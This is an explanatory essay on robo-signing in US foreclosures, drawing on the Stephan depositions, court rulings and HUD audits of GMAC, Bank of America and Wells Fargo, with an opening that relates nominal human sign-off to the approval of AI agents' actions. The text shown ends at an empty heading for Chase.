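# Robo-signing in US foreclosures and what it teaches about human sign-off on the work of AI agents

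## What a foreclosure affidavit was supposed to prove

Robo-signing is when people sign legal documents in bulk without checking the facts in them. The term became widely known in the autumn of 2010, after employees of large mortgage companies testified about signing foreclosure papers by the thousand. Several companies halted foreclosures while they reviewed their procedures, and in 2012 five of the largest agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which insures many home loans, sent auditors to those five. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews for Five Mortgage Servicers* (2012), from HUD's Office of Inspector General, defines robo-signing as "signing documents automatically without performing a due diligence review or verification of the facts".

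The same kind of arrangement now exists for AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Organizations that use them often keep a human in the loop, which means a person must approve an action before it takes effect, typically by answering an approval prompt. As in foreclosures, the reviewer receives a large volume of work that is already prepared and is accountable for approving it. The foreclosure cases produced sworn testimony, audits and court opinions, a fuller record than most failures of human review leave. They bear on the practical question of how a required human review becomes a formality and what would have prevented that.

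### Servicers and the two routes to foreclosure

Many American homeowners send their mortgage payments to a company that does not own their loan. This company, the servicer, passes the money to the loan's owner and runs the foreclosure if the borrower defaults. The owner is often a trust that holds a large pool of mortgages for investors. In 2010, the Georgetown law professor Adam Levitin told a House subcommittee that such pools held about 60 percent of outstanding home loans by value (*Robo-Signing, Chain of Title, Loss Mitigation, and Other Issues in Mortgage Servicing*).

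Levitin divided the servicing business into three lines of work. Payment processing is easy to automate and gets cheaper with size. Default management, which covers collections and foreclosure, can also be automated because it needs no negotiation with the homeowner. Loss mitigation, the search for an alternative to foreclosure such as a repayment plan or a modified loan, needs a trained employee to negotiate each case. A servicer earned roughly $500 to $1,000 a year on a $200,000 loan. Defaults were rare before they began to climb in 2007, and during that time the fee gave servicers a strong reason to invest in payment processing and very little reason to train negotiators.

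State law governs most of the foreclosure process. In a judicial foreclosure, the servicer files a lawsuit and a court must approve the sale of the home. In a nonjudicial foreclosure, a "power of sale" clause in the loan documents allows a sale without court approval once the borrower has received the notices that state law requires. *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) explains that both types of foreclosure require a valid mortgage between the borrower and the mortgage holder, and a default or other breach of the contract by the borrower.

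The judicial and nonjudicial routes differ in who has to go to court about those facts. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, noted in *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011) that a servicer in a nonjudicial state usually files no evidence with anyone. A borrower who thinks the foreclosure is wrong has to sue. In many states that means asking for an injunction, showing a likelihood of winning, and perhaps posting a bond. The GAO cited July 2008 HUD figures showing that 25 states normally used the nonjudicial route, 19 the judicial route, and six both. HUD's auditors later used a list of 23 judicial states and jurisdictions. The counts differ partly because some states use both routes.

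Robo-signing is mostly associated with the judicial states, because foreclosure there required a sworn affidavit. Servicers were not necessarily more careful elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service observed that the affidavit requirement arguably made bad paperwork easier to discover. Katherine Porter (2010), a law professor who testified before the panel overseeing the federal bank bailout, thought it reasonable to worry that nobody was verifying the facts at all in nonjudicial foreclosures.

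### How a court can take a home on paper

A servicer usually proves its case with an affidavit, a written statement of fact sworn to be true, which a court can accept in place of live testimony. According to the Federal Reserve and three other banking regulators, which examined 14 large servicers in late 2010, a basic affidavit names the loan's owner, gives the default status and lists the amounts due in principal, interest, penalties and fees. It is often the main basis on which a court orders a foreclosure without hearing anyone in person.

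The signer must have personal knowledge of the stated facts. Without it, the affidavit is hearsay, and a court generally cannot admit it as evidence. Servicer employees don't witness a borrower missing a payment, so a signer gains this knowledge by examining business records. According to Levitin, the signer must at least open the loan's payment history in the servicer's computer system and check it against the facts alleged in the complaint. On a simple file, a person could do this in minutes.

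The other relevant procedure is summary judgment, in which a judge rules on the papers without a trial because no material fact is disputed. If the servicer files a sworn statement of the debt and the borrower files nothing to contradict it, there is no factual dispute for a trial to settle. Many cases end more simply, in a default judgment, which a court enters when the borrower does not respond. Levitin described this as the norm in foreclosure. After the ruling, the court sets a sale date and the home is sold at a public auction, usually run by a local official such as a sheriff's representative. If nobody bids above the minimum, the home goes to the mortgage holder.

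Bank executives argued in 2010 that flaws in the paperwork mattered little because the borrowers had stopped paying. Porter accepted that thousands of homeowners had stopped paying but called this irrelevant. She thought the argument was a little like denying someone a trial because they are so obviously guilty. The paperwork also matters because an affidavit establishes the amount owed as well as the default. That amount affects what a borrower must pay to stop the foreclosure, and in most states the lender can pursue the borrower for a shortfall after the sale.

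### One file, four checks

Suppose a borrower in a state where foreclosures go through court has fallen several months behind on the mortgage. Four people handle the file before the home is sold.

**The law firm.** The servicer refers the case to outside lawyers, who typically draft both the complaint and the affidavit. They are well placed to catch legal defects, such as the wrong plaintiff, a missing transfer of the loan, or a late notice, but they have to rely on the servicer for the balance owed. Servicers also gave the firms little reason to focus on accuracy. Regulators found that when servicers monitored their lawyers, they often looked at responsiveness and timeliness, or checked for liability insurance, and did not assess the documents themselves. Some servicers assumed that the loans' investors were supervising the firms.

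**The signer.** The draft then goes to an employee or contractor who swears to it. Of the four, only the signer both has a duty to know the facts of the account and can, at least in principle, look at the account itself. A signer who checks it can catch a fee charged twice, a payment missing from the total, or a borrower who has since entered a trial loan modification. A busy signer may instead assume that the lawyers drafted carefully and that colleagues supplied the right numbers. The Congressional Research Service found this kind of reliance in the 2010 depositions, including that of Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage. At Chase, HUD's auditors found that foreclosure lawyers had read-only access to some screens of the servicing system, the database of balances, payments, fees and notes for each loan, and occasionally sent over affidavits with the debt already filled in. A signer who relied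 on the lawyers for that figure was relying on the servicer's own number.

A notary confirms the signer's identity and, for an affidavit, administers the oath, but does not vouch for the facts. Notarization is meant to make a named person, present on a stated date, responsible for the statement and liable to perjury charges for lying. This step should catch an impostor or an absent signer, and the oath may make a careless signer hesitate. But the notaries at the servicers HUD reviewed also had other duties, and an employee with other work to do might easily stamp whatever a colleague had already signed.

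Courts depend on the two sides to expose each other's errors, but most borrowers in foreclosure cases never appear. Levitin told Congress that judges routinely handle dozens or hundreds of these cases in a sitting, most with only the lender's lawyer present. A judge can notice a missing document or an inconsistency on the page but cannot inspect the servicer's books. A false affidavit rarely looks false, so the judge has to rely on the signature and the notary's seal. In a September 2010 order quoted by the Congressional Research Service, a Maine court called it "a serious and troubling matter" to file such papers without regard for their accuracy, since a court might never be able to verify them.

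A hypothetical example shows how many more errors get through when each check relies on the one before. Suppose the lawyer, the signer and the judge each independently catch 80 percent of the factual errors that reach them. Of 1,000 files with an error, 200 get past the lawyer, 40 past the signer and 8 past the judge. If the signer instead trusts the lawyer and the judge trusts the signer, all 200 files that get past the lawyer also get past the judge, with the same number of signatures on each file as before.

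Even a careful signer could miss some errors when comparing an affidavit with the servicing system. An independent check uses evidence or reasoning other than what produced the item being checked, and this comparison is only partly independent. It will reveal a figure that someone copied wrongly, and it may reveal an odd entry in the payment history. It cannot reveal a payment that the servicer received but never recorded, because the affidavit and the system then contain the same mistake. Only the borrower, with a bank statement, is likely to find that error.

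### What the software did, and how much work there was

Workflow software, not AI, did much of the work around these four checks. The servicing system stored the numbers. Templates supplied the standard wording, so a new affidavit needed little more than names, dates and amounts. Vendors' platforms passed requests and documents between servicers and law firms. One vendor, Lender Processing Services, supported servicing and foreclosure work across the industry, and some servicers also left oversight of the law firms to similar vendors.

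People still had to compare each draft with the account, sign it, swear to it, rule on the case and handle any negotiation with the borrower. Faster drafting therefore gave signers more affidavits to check without making payment histories any quicker to read. The regulators also found that most of the servicers lacked a clear audit trail from the figures in their court filings back to their own records, so anyone checking a signer's work later could not easily reconstruct what the system had shown on the day of signing.

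The Federal Reserve estimated that nearly 54 million first mortgages were outstanding at the end of 2010. Of these, 2.4 million were in the foreclosure process and another two million were at least 90 days overdue. GAO's estimate was similar, with 4.63 percent of about 50 million loans in foreclosure, up from 1 percent in early 2006. The 14 servicers that regulators examined handled more than two-thirds of the market. During 2009 and 2010, each processed between 100 and more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month, depending on its size.

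Real review was possible even at the upper end. At 15 minutes a file, 25,000 files take 6,250 hours, which is the monthly work of about 39 full-time employees. The true figure might be several times higher, because difficult files would take longer and many cases needed more than one document, but a major bank could still meet that payroll. The regulators found that servicers commonly assigned too few people to review, sign and notarize affidavits, and that they put undue emphasis on output and deadlines.

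### Nominal sign-off and substantive review

A nominal sign-off is a required human approval that is recorded but has no realistic chance of changing the outcome. A substantive review is an examination by someone with the time, evidence, competence and authority to find an error and stop the action. The law required a substantive review, but a robo-signed affidavit provided only a nominal sign-off. The two look the same on paper because the wording, signature and seal are identical.

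Robo-signing is one of several ways a sign-off can become nominal. A conscientious signer may read every line but have no access to the payment history, and so have nothing to check the lines against. Another may find a wrong balance but have no power to hold the file back. Telling either of them to be more careful would change very little.

The Congressional Research Service stressed that an improperly signed affidavit could still be accurate, and that a servicer could often replace it with a proper one and continue the foreclosure. The number of robo-signed affidavits measures how many files had a signer who would not have caught an error, so it is a poor guide to the number of wrongful foreclosures.

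## One signer at GMAC Mortgage

Jeffrey Stephan led the team that signed foreclosure documents at GMAC Mortgage, a servicer with about 2.4 million loans. As the team's only authorized signer, he signed several thousand documents a month for cases all over the country. A lawyer questioned him under oath on June 7, 2010. The transcript, the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), contains his own account of how he did the job.

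The lawsuit concerned a house in Denmark, Maine. Nicolle Bradbury had borrowed $75,000 against it in 2003 and later fell behind on the loan. Fannie Mae, the government-controlled company that owned the loan, sued to foreclose in 2009, with GMAC as its servicer. Fannie Mae asked for summary judgment and relied partly on an affidavit that Stephan had signed on August 5, 2009. In January 2010, the court ruled that Bradbury was liable on the debt. Her volunteer lawyer, Thomas Cox, then got the court's permission to question Stephan. Stephan recognized his signature but did not remember signing the affidavit.

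### The path of a document

An outside law firm drafted each affidavit, filled in the amounts due and uploaded it to LPS, the platform GMAC used to exchange documents with its lawyers. Some of Stephan's 14 staff printed the documents, and others prepared them for signature, mainly by stamping his name and title into the blanks. Each employee then brought him a folder of documents, which he signed and handed back. The staff took them to one of about six notaries in the department. After notarization, the staff checked that no notary line was empty and sent each document back to the law firm by Federal Express.

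Stephan did not appear before the notary, although the last page of the Bradbury affidavit certified that he had "personally appeared" and sworn that the contents were true. He had described the same habit six months earlier in a Florida foreclosure case, agreeing in the Circuit Court for Palm Beach County's *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009) that notaries commonly completed a document the day after he signed it, as they caught up with the backlog. Some of the notaries were on his own team and would have had to correct their supervisor to insist on the oath. He did not know whether GMAC had any procedure for a notary who wanted to object.

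The document gained a name, a signature and a seal, but no one in the department except Stephan compared any of its contents with GMAC's records. When Cox asked Stephan whether the staff verified anything before the affidavit reached him, a lawyer for Fannie Mae and GMAC told Stephan not to answer, citing attorney-client privilege. Cox then read out Stephan's Florida testimony that the staff "do not go into the system and verify the information as accurate", and Stephan confirmed it.

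### What he swore and what he checked

Cox (2010) reproduced the full Bradbury affidavit in *Foreclosed Justice*, his written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. He wrote that the affidavit looks straightforward to an unsuspecting eye. The table compares its main statements with Stephan's account of his usual practice.

| What Stephan swore | What he did, by his own account |
|---|---|
| He had the mortgage records under his custody and control. | He could view the electronic record on a computer. He had no paper file and no control over the system. |
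| True copies of the promissory note, the mortgage, its assignment to Fannie Mae and the default notice accompanied the affidavit. | He did not inspect the exhibits or check that they were there. Nobody else in the department checked for them either. |
| Bradbury had missed her payments since October 2008. | He checked the due date if the affidavit gave one. |
| GMAC sent her a default notice in November 2008, and she did not catch up in time. | He did not know whether this was true. |
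| She owed the stated principal, interest and charges. | He compared the main figures with GMAC's servicing system. |

He also looked at the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign for the company in question. He did not read every paragraph. After some hesitation, he agreed that he did not know whether anything in such an affidavit was true except the due date and the balances. He used the same method for every affidavit he signed.

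Stephan did not fully check even the figures. The Bradbury affidavit listed $74,343.47 in principal, $3,867.06 in interest, $512.28 in late fees, $1,453.23 that the servicer had advanced for escrow costs such as taxes and insurance, and $101.25 for property inspections. It subtracted a "suspense balance" of $142.20, which is normally money a servicer has received but not yet applied to the loan. The total was about $80,135 before lawyers' fees. Stephan testified that he looked at principal, interest, late charges and escrow. When Cox asked what else he looked at in the system, he mentioned only the borrower's name, which leaves out the inspection fees and the suspense balance. He also did not break the escrow figure down "to the penny" and accepted it if it looked right on the screen.

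Stephan could not have caught an error in the system itself through such a comparison. He had never worked in the unit that received borrowers' payments and had no training in how it operated. He did not know how staff entered the payment data or what GMAC did to keep that data accurate.

The affidavit did contain a substantive flaw, though not in its figures. GMAC had agreed to modify Bradbury's loan in October 2007, which changed the terms of both the note and the mortgage. When the case reached Maine's highest court, Justice Levy (2011) pointed out in a dissent in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* that the affidavit promised true copies of the loan documents but left out the modification agreement. Stephan had testified that modifications show up in the servicing system, but he did not know whether the affidavits he signed mentioned them. The system he used for his check therefore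 probably contained the information that would have exposed the omission, but he would have had to look at more than the balances and then turn to the exhibits.

### Who knew what

The law firm knew what a Maine court required, but it did not know who would swear to the facts. It had left the signer's name blank for GMAC to stamp in. Cox, who had spent years representing banks in foreclosure cases, argued that a lawyer who does not know who the signer is cannot judge whether that person is a competent witness. A careful lawyer should also have wondered what else a "limited signing officer" did for the company. Stephan said that his only foreclosure work was signing documents.

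Stephan knew much more about mortgage accounts than about the lawsuits. He had worked in collections and foreclosure since 1992, and as a foreclosure specialist at GMAC from 2004 to 2007, he had calculated the amounts for court judgments himself. He had no training in summary judgment, and he understood the affidavit as a step that confirmed the amount due after a borrower had contested the case. But he knew that judges relied on the affidavits.

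In the Florida deposition, he said he took it at face value that his team had checked the documents. The team relied on the law firms to have the right information, and the law firms, he agreed, had to rely on GMAC's business records. Responsibility for accuracy thus passed from GMAC to its lawyers and back, and everyone involved could point to someone else who had presumably checked. In Maine he went further and claimed that he checked the figures himself. Both accounts may be right, because the Florida questions dealt mostly with other kinds of documents.

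In one of those documents, Stephan had sworn that the original promissory note in the Florida case was missing and that the complaint came with a true copy. The homeowners' lawyer showed him the complaint, which had no copy attached, and then a version of the note that had since turned up. Stephan said that a team in Minnesota searched for missing notes and that the lawyers decided when an affidavit was needed. He did not review the notes himself because, he said, that was not part of his job.

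The same affidavit stated that he had personal knowledge of the facts. When asked whether that was accurate, he said yes, but added that he had no specific knowledge of this account and understood in general how the other department looked for documents. He seems to have treated familiarity with a procedure as knowledge of its result. Someone who thinks this way can sign thousands of false statements of personal knowledge without feeling that he is lying.

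The people involved also had little chance to talk to each other. The only messages Stephan received from lawyers were complaints that a document was late. According to Cox, most of the major servicers required their lawyers to communicate through computer systems and discouraged or prohibited phone calls. A lawyer who doubted a balance, or a signer who didn't understand a paragraph, could not easily ask the person who might know.

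### Seventy-two seconds

Cox asked Stephan how many documents he received in a day, and Stephan estimated about 400 new requests from the law firms. Later, Cox asked how long it took to process a summary judgment affidavit. "Anywhere from five to 10 minutes, off the top of my head," Stephan answered.

At five minutes each, 400 documents take a little over 33 hours, and at ten minutes each, almost 67. An eight-hour day with no breaks allows 72 seconds per document. His monthly estimates give much the same result, assuming 21 eight-hour working days a month.

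| Documents a month | Hours needed at 5 to 10 minutes each | Time available for each document |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (his low estimate in June 2010) | 500 to 1,000 | 101 seconds |
| 8,000 (his high estimate in June 2010) | 667 to 1,333 | 76 seconds |
| 10,000 (his estimate in December 2009) | 833 to 1,667 | 60 seconds |

Press reports often gave Stephan somewhat more time per document. The ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered 'Robo-Signer,' Halting Foreclosures in 23 States* calculated that 10,000 documents a month left him a minute and a half for each. That rate would require 250 hours a month, or eight hours a day for 31 days. One minute is closer but still too high, because he also supervised his staff and ran a second team that transferred loans to other servicers. He thought he had been signing more documents in August 2009 than in December. If so, he averaged less than a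 minute per document in the month he signed the affidavit that helped establish Bradbury's liability.

These numbers do not quite prove that his testimony was false. His estimate of five to ten minutes referred to summary judgment affidavits, but the 400 documents also included mortgage assignments and deeds, which might take only seconds to sign. If each of those other documents took 20 seconds, he could have signed all 400 in an eight-hour day as long as no more than about 36 were affidavits at ten minutes each, or about 74 at five minutes each. That is less than a tenth of the pile at the slower pace and less than a fifth at the faster one. Cox did not ask him how many of the documents were summary judgment affidavits.

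Stephan also insisted that he checked the numbers on every summary judgment affidavit. If the check was little more than a glance, this is easier to believe than his estimate of the time, because someone who knows the screens well could open an account and compare four figures in 72 seconds. Summaries of the deposition sometimes left out his claim that he checked the numbers. ProPublica, for example, reported that neither he nor his team verified the information. The Maine judge who later imposed sanctions over the affidavit accepted that Stephan did "some limited checking of figures".

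The schedule left almost no time to act on a discrepancy. Suppose one document in 20 had a figure that didn't match, and each mismatch took ten minutes to resolve. The 20 problem files in a day's 400 would take three hours and 20 minutes, leaving 44 seconds for each of the other 380. Each error Stephan pursued would leave him less time to check the remaining files. He described comparing the figures and then signing, and mentioned no step for sending a document back.

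Hiring enough signers would not have been expensive for a company of this size. By Stephan's own estimate of the time they took, a day's documents needed roughly four to eight full-time signers. At 15 minutes a file, the figure used earlier for a fuller review, they needed 12 or 13. Cox told Congress that it was cheaper for GMAC to pay Stephan a low wage than to hire and train enough people with real knowledge of the loans. Cox opposed the company in court, but these estimates support him on the staffing. In November 2010, an executive of GMAC's parent company testified that it had increased the number of employees handling foreclosure documents.

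### The conditions of the job

Stephan's pay did not depend on how many documents he or his department processed, whereas some other banks set production quotas. He testified that his method followed GMAC's policies and procedures, and he would have learned nothing in his training to suggest otherwise.

That training lasted three days. Another team lead sat beside him and showed him how to review the documents, with no manual or other written material. Stephan described it as mostly a "rehash" of the computer system, which he already knew from his earlier work. Such training passes on whatever the previous person did. If that person had stopped reading the exhibits, a new signer would have no written standard showing that they should be read.

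At the time of the deposition, GMAC offered Stephan's department no quality assurance training, and he had never received any. He kept no log of what he signed. The notaries kept logs, but those would show only that a document had been notarized, not what anyone had compared. A manager therefore had no record from Stephan of how often he found a mistake or how long he spent on a file.

A more diligent person in Stephan's job would have faced most of the same limits. Still, Stephan could have noticed more than he did, particularly in the sworn statements about himself. For example, he could tell without the servicing system that he had never stood before the notary.

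### What the Maine courts did

In January 2010, the judge in the Bradbury case accepted that Bradbury was liable, a finding that depended largely on statements Stephan did not check, such as those about the existence of the loan documents and the notice of default. But the judge found that there was still a genuine dispute over the amount owed, which Stephan did check, and left it for trial.

After the deposition, Fannie Mae submitted a properly sworn replacement affidavit and asked the court to uphold its ruling and also settle the amount. Bradbury asked the court to reverse the ruling. Judge Powers decided both motions on September 24, 2010, in an order that Cox later gave to Congress. He withdrew the January ruling and sent the case to trial because of defects in the lawyers' statement of facts. It omitted the street address of the house and did not show that the default notice had met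 Maine's legal requirements. A new affidavit could not fix either problem. A lawyer or judge could have found both by comparing the filing with the rules, but the court had missed them in January.

Judge Powers ruled separately on Stephan's affidavit. Under Maine's rules, a party that submits a summary judgment affidavit in bad faith must pay the other side's resulting expenses, and the court may also hold an offender in contempt. Fannie Mae called the problem a "procedural deficiency", but Powers found bad faith, chiefly because GMAC had kept up the practice after a Florida court sanctioned it for the same thing in 2006. He ordered Fannie Mae to pay for the deposition and the resulting motion but declined to consider contempt. He also refused to restrict circulation of the deposition transcript, which was already helping to set off the national halt in foreclosures.

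The bill came to $23,779.36, or about three or four dollars for each document Stephan signed in a month at his 2010 pace. That was a large sum for a dispute over a $75,000 loan, but it could hardly have changed the economics of signing 400 documents a day.

Fannie Mae then asked the court to dismiss its own lawsuit. The court did so without prejudice, meaning Fannie Mae could sue again. Bradbury appealed, arguing mainly that the court should have held GMAC in contempt. In December 2011, the Maine Supreme Judicial Court ruled against her five to one. Writing for the majority, Justice Gorman called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but found that the trial judge had acted within his discretion. Gorman added that the judge could also have imposed a much heavier penalty. The majority gave weight to the fact that no state or federal court had ever made a contempt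 finding under this rule.

Levy thought the judge should at least have held a hearing before deciding against contempt. Stephan had admitted to signing thousands of documents a month in this way, and GMAC had already been sanctioned in Florida, so there was good reason to think the misconduct went well beyond one case. A court that found contempt would have to consider a penalty large enough to deter such misconduct elsewhere. Levy also stressed how hard it is for a judge to spot a false affidavit, which weakens the majority's argument from precedent. Courts may have had few occasions to use the contempt power because they so rarely found out how a signer worked.

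The state supreme court's decision left the dismissal in place. Fannie Mae could still pursue the debt, but it would have to file a new complaint with new evidence. The Portland Press Herald's *State supreme court upholds ruling in robo signing foreclosure case* (2011) described the decision as allowing GMAC to foreclose on the house, which is not strictly accurate.

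## Signing departments at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Chase

GMAC had one authorized signer on Stephan's team. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Chase divided the work among many people, so more employees had a chance to notice the problem and object, and some did. Starting in October 2010, HUD's auditors visited the three banks' offices and asked how staff had signed foreclosure documents over the previous two years. They published a memorandum on each bank in March 2012.

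The Justice Department used the auditors' findings to negotiate the 2012 settlement. Because those talks were still going on, the HUD Office of Inspector General treated its drafts as privileged and did not let the banks comment on them, so the banks could not correct misunderstandings before publication. The auditors also had better access to some banks than to others, so a practice they recorded at only one bank may have existed elsewhere.

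### Bank of America

Bank of America became the country's largest servicer when it bought Countrywide in 2008. Barbara Desoer, president of its home loans business, told the Senate Banking Committee that the bank serviced nearly 14 million loans, one in five US mortgages (*Testimony of Barbara Desoer*, 2010). She said the surge in foreclosures and loan modifications had severely strained systems designed for much lower volumes.

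Bank of America resisted the review. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), the bank's lawyers sat in on interviews, stopped employees from answering some questions and took them aside before they answered others. The Justice Department then compelled testimony, and 17 people testified under oath. This is the strongest evidence the auditors obtained at any of the three banks.

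Bank of America's shipping logs list 809,000 foreclosure documents from October 2008 to September 2010, but the auditors knew the data were incomplete. The monthly total ranged from 4,000 in November 2009 to more than 64,000 in April 2010. The auditors published monthly counts for four managers, and all four counts dropped sharply in the same two months at the end of 2009, so either records are missing for that period or the work paused. The ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 documents over the two years.

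As volume grew, the bank needed more signers. One employee testified that she had instructions to recruit them by email. A vice president from an unrelated business unit had to sign foreclosure documents, and some employees signed them during meetings about other things. A former employee described signing stacks 12 to 18 inches high.

Another manager testified that someone had volunteered her. The vice president in charge of foreclosure told her that the information had already been verified and that she "just simply needed to locate the sticky in which it had Sign Here". She trusted this because the vice president had said it. Because the sticker marked the signature line, she could go straight there and sign without seeing any of the statements she was swearing to.

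Three of the managers in the memorandum belonged to one chain of command. Manager 3, a vice president, oversaw the document execution group and signed 36,885 documents. Manager 1 reported to her and signed 46,936. Manager 2 reported to Manager 1 and signed 67,908. None of them verified the contents. Manager 1 said that "the process was just to sign the document" and that her supervisor knew and approved.

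Manager 2 testified that she spent one and a half to two hours a day signing documents, at two to three minutes each. The logs show her signature on 8,884 documents in July 2010. At two hours a day over that month's 21 working days, she had at most 42 hours to sign them, or 17 seconds per document. At two to three minutes each, they would have taken 296 to 444 hours, or 14 to 21 hours every working day.

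Duplicates may explain part of the gap. One notary thought half of the documents were duplicates, and if Manager 2 spent no time on second copies, she had 34 seconds for each original. Manager 2 may also have been thinking of quieter periods, since her estimate is consistent with the logs in 10 of the 24 months. But even three minutes would not have amounted to a review. She said she read the first paragraph and then looked for the sticker. She knew the bank's computer system contained information about the loan but did not routinely look at it.

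The performance reviews of document execution staff contain hourly production standards that are easy to mistake for signing quotas. The table compares them with the signing pace of two managers.

| Task | Standard or pace | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Staff processing affidavits | 49 an hour | 73 seconds |
| Staff processing mortgage assignments | 51 an hour | 71 seconds |
| Staff processing a category called "DocEx" | 46 an hour | 78 seconds |
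| Notarizing | 75 to 80 an hour | 45 to 48 seconds |
| Manager 4 signing, by her own estimate | 100 in half an hour or less | 18 seconds or less |
| Manager 2 signing in July 2010 | 8,884 in at most 42 hours | 17 seconds or less |

The first three standards probably applied to clerical handling, because another review in the same group rated an employee on printing, "prepping", stapling and notarizing. The auditors found no hourly standard for managers who signed. Bank of America's managers denied having a quota system, and one called an employee's rate of 40 affidavits an hour low but acceptable. The managers who signed fastest therefore seem to have had no quota, although the documents they signed were prepared by employees who had hourly targets.

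**Quality control.** Quality control employees for the document execution group testified that they focused on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible. Manager 1 said her department checked documents only for formatting and spelling. Such checks can make a false affidavit look more reliable to a judge. The quality control group reported to Manager 3, who ran the signing operation and signed thousands of documents herself. She did not recall any written policies for it.

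The bank assigned personnel in India to verify the amounts in foreclosure documents, but the auditors learned this only from sworn testimony. The employees who testified could not explain how the verification worked. Manager 3 was also unfamiliar with the process, and the bank gave the auditors no policies that covered it.

Even if the work in India was careful, a signer who did not know what it covered could not tell which statements in an affidavit nobody had checked. A check of the amounts, for instance, would not show whether the borrower had received a default notice. Desoer told the Senate that a "multi-step quality assessment process" verified the key facts before an affidavit went to a bank officer for signature. Her description matches the signers' testimony that the checking was supposed to be finished before they received the document. She said that in future the signer would review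 every affidavit individually.

Notary 1 notarized 77,447 documents in two years, more than anyone else in the logs. When she started, her department handled 60 to 200 documents a day. She said that later 10,000 to 20,000 sat in an in-box. The busiest month in the logs averaged about 3,000 documents per working day, so she was probably describing a backlog. The department had 24 to 48 hours to process documents. When employees told their supervisors that this was unreasonable, the supervisors told them to carry on.

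Notary 1 also questioned notarizing documents without the signer present. Management told her that this was acceptable if she knew the signer and the signature. It also told her to stop checking the details on assignments, deeds and affidavits, although this extra check had required no additional staff. The only reason the auditors recorded was the time it took.

When the memorandum came out, a Bank of America spokesman said it described activities from over a year earlier "that have been addressed", according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*.

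### Wells Fargo

The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes how the bank limited auditors' access to staff at its office in Fort Mill, South Carolina. The bank named 14 signers and notaries, had its own lawyers interview them first, and then offered the auditors only five. It held back the other nine because they had reported questionable practices to its lawyers. After negotiations, the auditors interviewed all of them and eventually reached 33 people, including 22 signers. The bank insisted that its managers and lawyers attend the interviews with the nine, and it chose and paid those employees' private lawyers.

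People interviewed under these conditions had little reason to exaggerate their employer's failings, so their admissions are fairly persuasive even though they were not made under oath. Their failure to mention a problem is much weaker evidence that it didn't exist.

Several signers said they had signed as many as 600 documents a day. A signer who did nothing else for eight hours would have 48 seconds for each one, and many of these signers had other work at the bank. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly as the signer. A few told the auditors that they did verify the data, but they signed very few affidavits.

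Wells Fargo gave signers the title "vice president of loan documentation". The signers told the auditors that the title only allowed them to sign and carried no other duties or authority. One had worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, another as a department store cashier and daycare worker, and a third on a factory production line. Chase also gave its signers titles such as vice president or assistant secretary so that they could sign. A judge who read such a title would reasonably assume that a senior officer had vouched for the affidavit and could have stopped it.

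The signers' lack of training and authority matters more than their former jobs, which attracted press attention. Even without a career in banking, a former bank teller could quickly learn to compare a balance with a screen. Wells Fargo did not train its signers until October 2010, and their title gave them only the power to sign. At Bank of America, auditors identified 23 people who had signed 820 documents without even the board's authorization.

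Signers told upper management that they could not handle the workload, and several employees raised concerns about swearing to personal knowledge they did not have. In a March 2008 email, management cut the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. It cited "attorney feedback", which presumably meant complaints from the outside law firms about delays. The auditors present the shorter deadline as management's answer to the objections, but they do not say when employees raised them.

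The email told signers they would receive their documents by 9 a.m. each day and return them by noon, and encouraged them to set aside 30 minutes for signing. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign, which left less than 18 seconds for each. The notaries would receive the documents at 12:30 and finish by 2 p.m. Following this schedule also made the notarizations false, because the documents reached the notaries half an hour after the signers were due to finish.

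The midlevel manager responsible for the affidavits began a two-week study on her own initiative, in which she and her staff read each affidavit and verified the information before signing it. She wanted to show conclusively that her department was understaffed, and to work out how many people it would need to prepare and sign affidavits properly.

She never got that number. Within a few days, the affidavits were so backlogged that upper management found out about what the auditors' account calls the "unauthorized study". Management told her to stop and go back to signing affidavits without reading them or verifying the data.

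A hypothetical calculation shows why the backlog appeared so quickly. Suppose each signer receives 100 affidavits a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes. A signer who spends an entire eight-hour day reviewing affidavits will finish 32 and leave 68. After three days, a team of ten is 2,040 affidavits behind. If each signer spent only the 30 minutes a day suggested in the email, they would finish two a day.

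This episode is the closest thing to an experiment in the HUD memoranda. The staff and the type of document stayed the same, but once people started reading the affidavits, the department could no longer keep up. Its normal output had depended on staff not reading them. However, the evidence comes from the manager's own account, and the auditors did not record how many affidavits her staff read or whether they found any mistakes. The episode therefore shows how a review would have slowed the work, but not how many errors it would have caught.

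The order also shows that upper management was monitoring processing speed. Managers intervened after a few days of slow processing, but had not done so during the years when affidavits went unread. Those who gave the order could not plausibly claim afterward to believe that the signers were checking the facts.

Around the start of October 2010, a Wells Fargo spokesman told HousingWire that the bank was satisfied its affidavits were accurate and that it audited, monitored and reviewed them daily. On October 27, the bank said it would file supplemental statements in about 55,000 foreclosure cases. MPR News' *Wells Fargo finds foreclosure lapses, will file more affidavits* (2010) quotes its explanation that in some instances "a final step in its processes", including a final review of the affidavit, had not strictly followed the required procedures. The bank said the problem did not affect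 the quality of its loan data and that it did not believe any improper foreclosures had resulted.

The phrase "final step" understates the omission, because that step was the signers' entire job. The auditors drew 21 Wells Fargo loans at random and concluded that, for all 21, someone had signed the affidavit without verifying the facts. The sample was too small to estimate the rate across the whole bank precisely, but the result does not fit occasional lapses.

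Wells Fargo assigned 160 employees to its own review and aimed to finish the new filings by mid-November. If they did nothing else for the remaining 13 working days, they had about 18 minutes per case. That is 60 times the 18 seconds implied by the 2008 timetable, though the estimate is rough because some of the work may have started earlier.

### Chase

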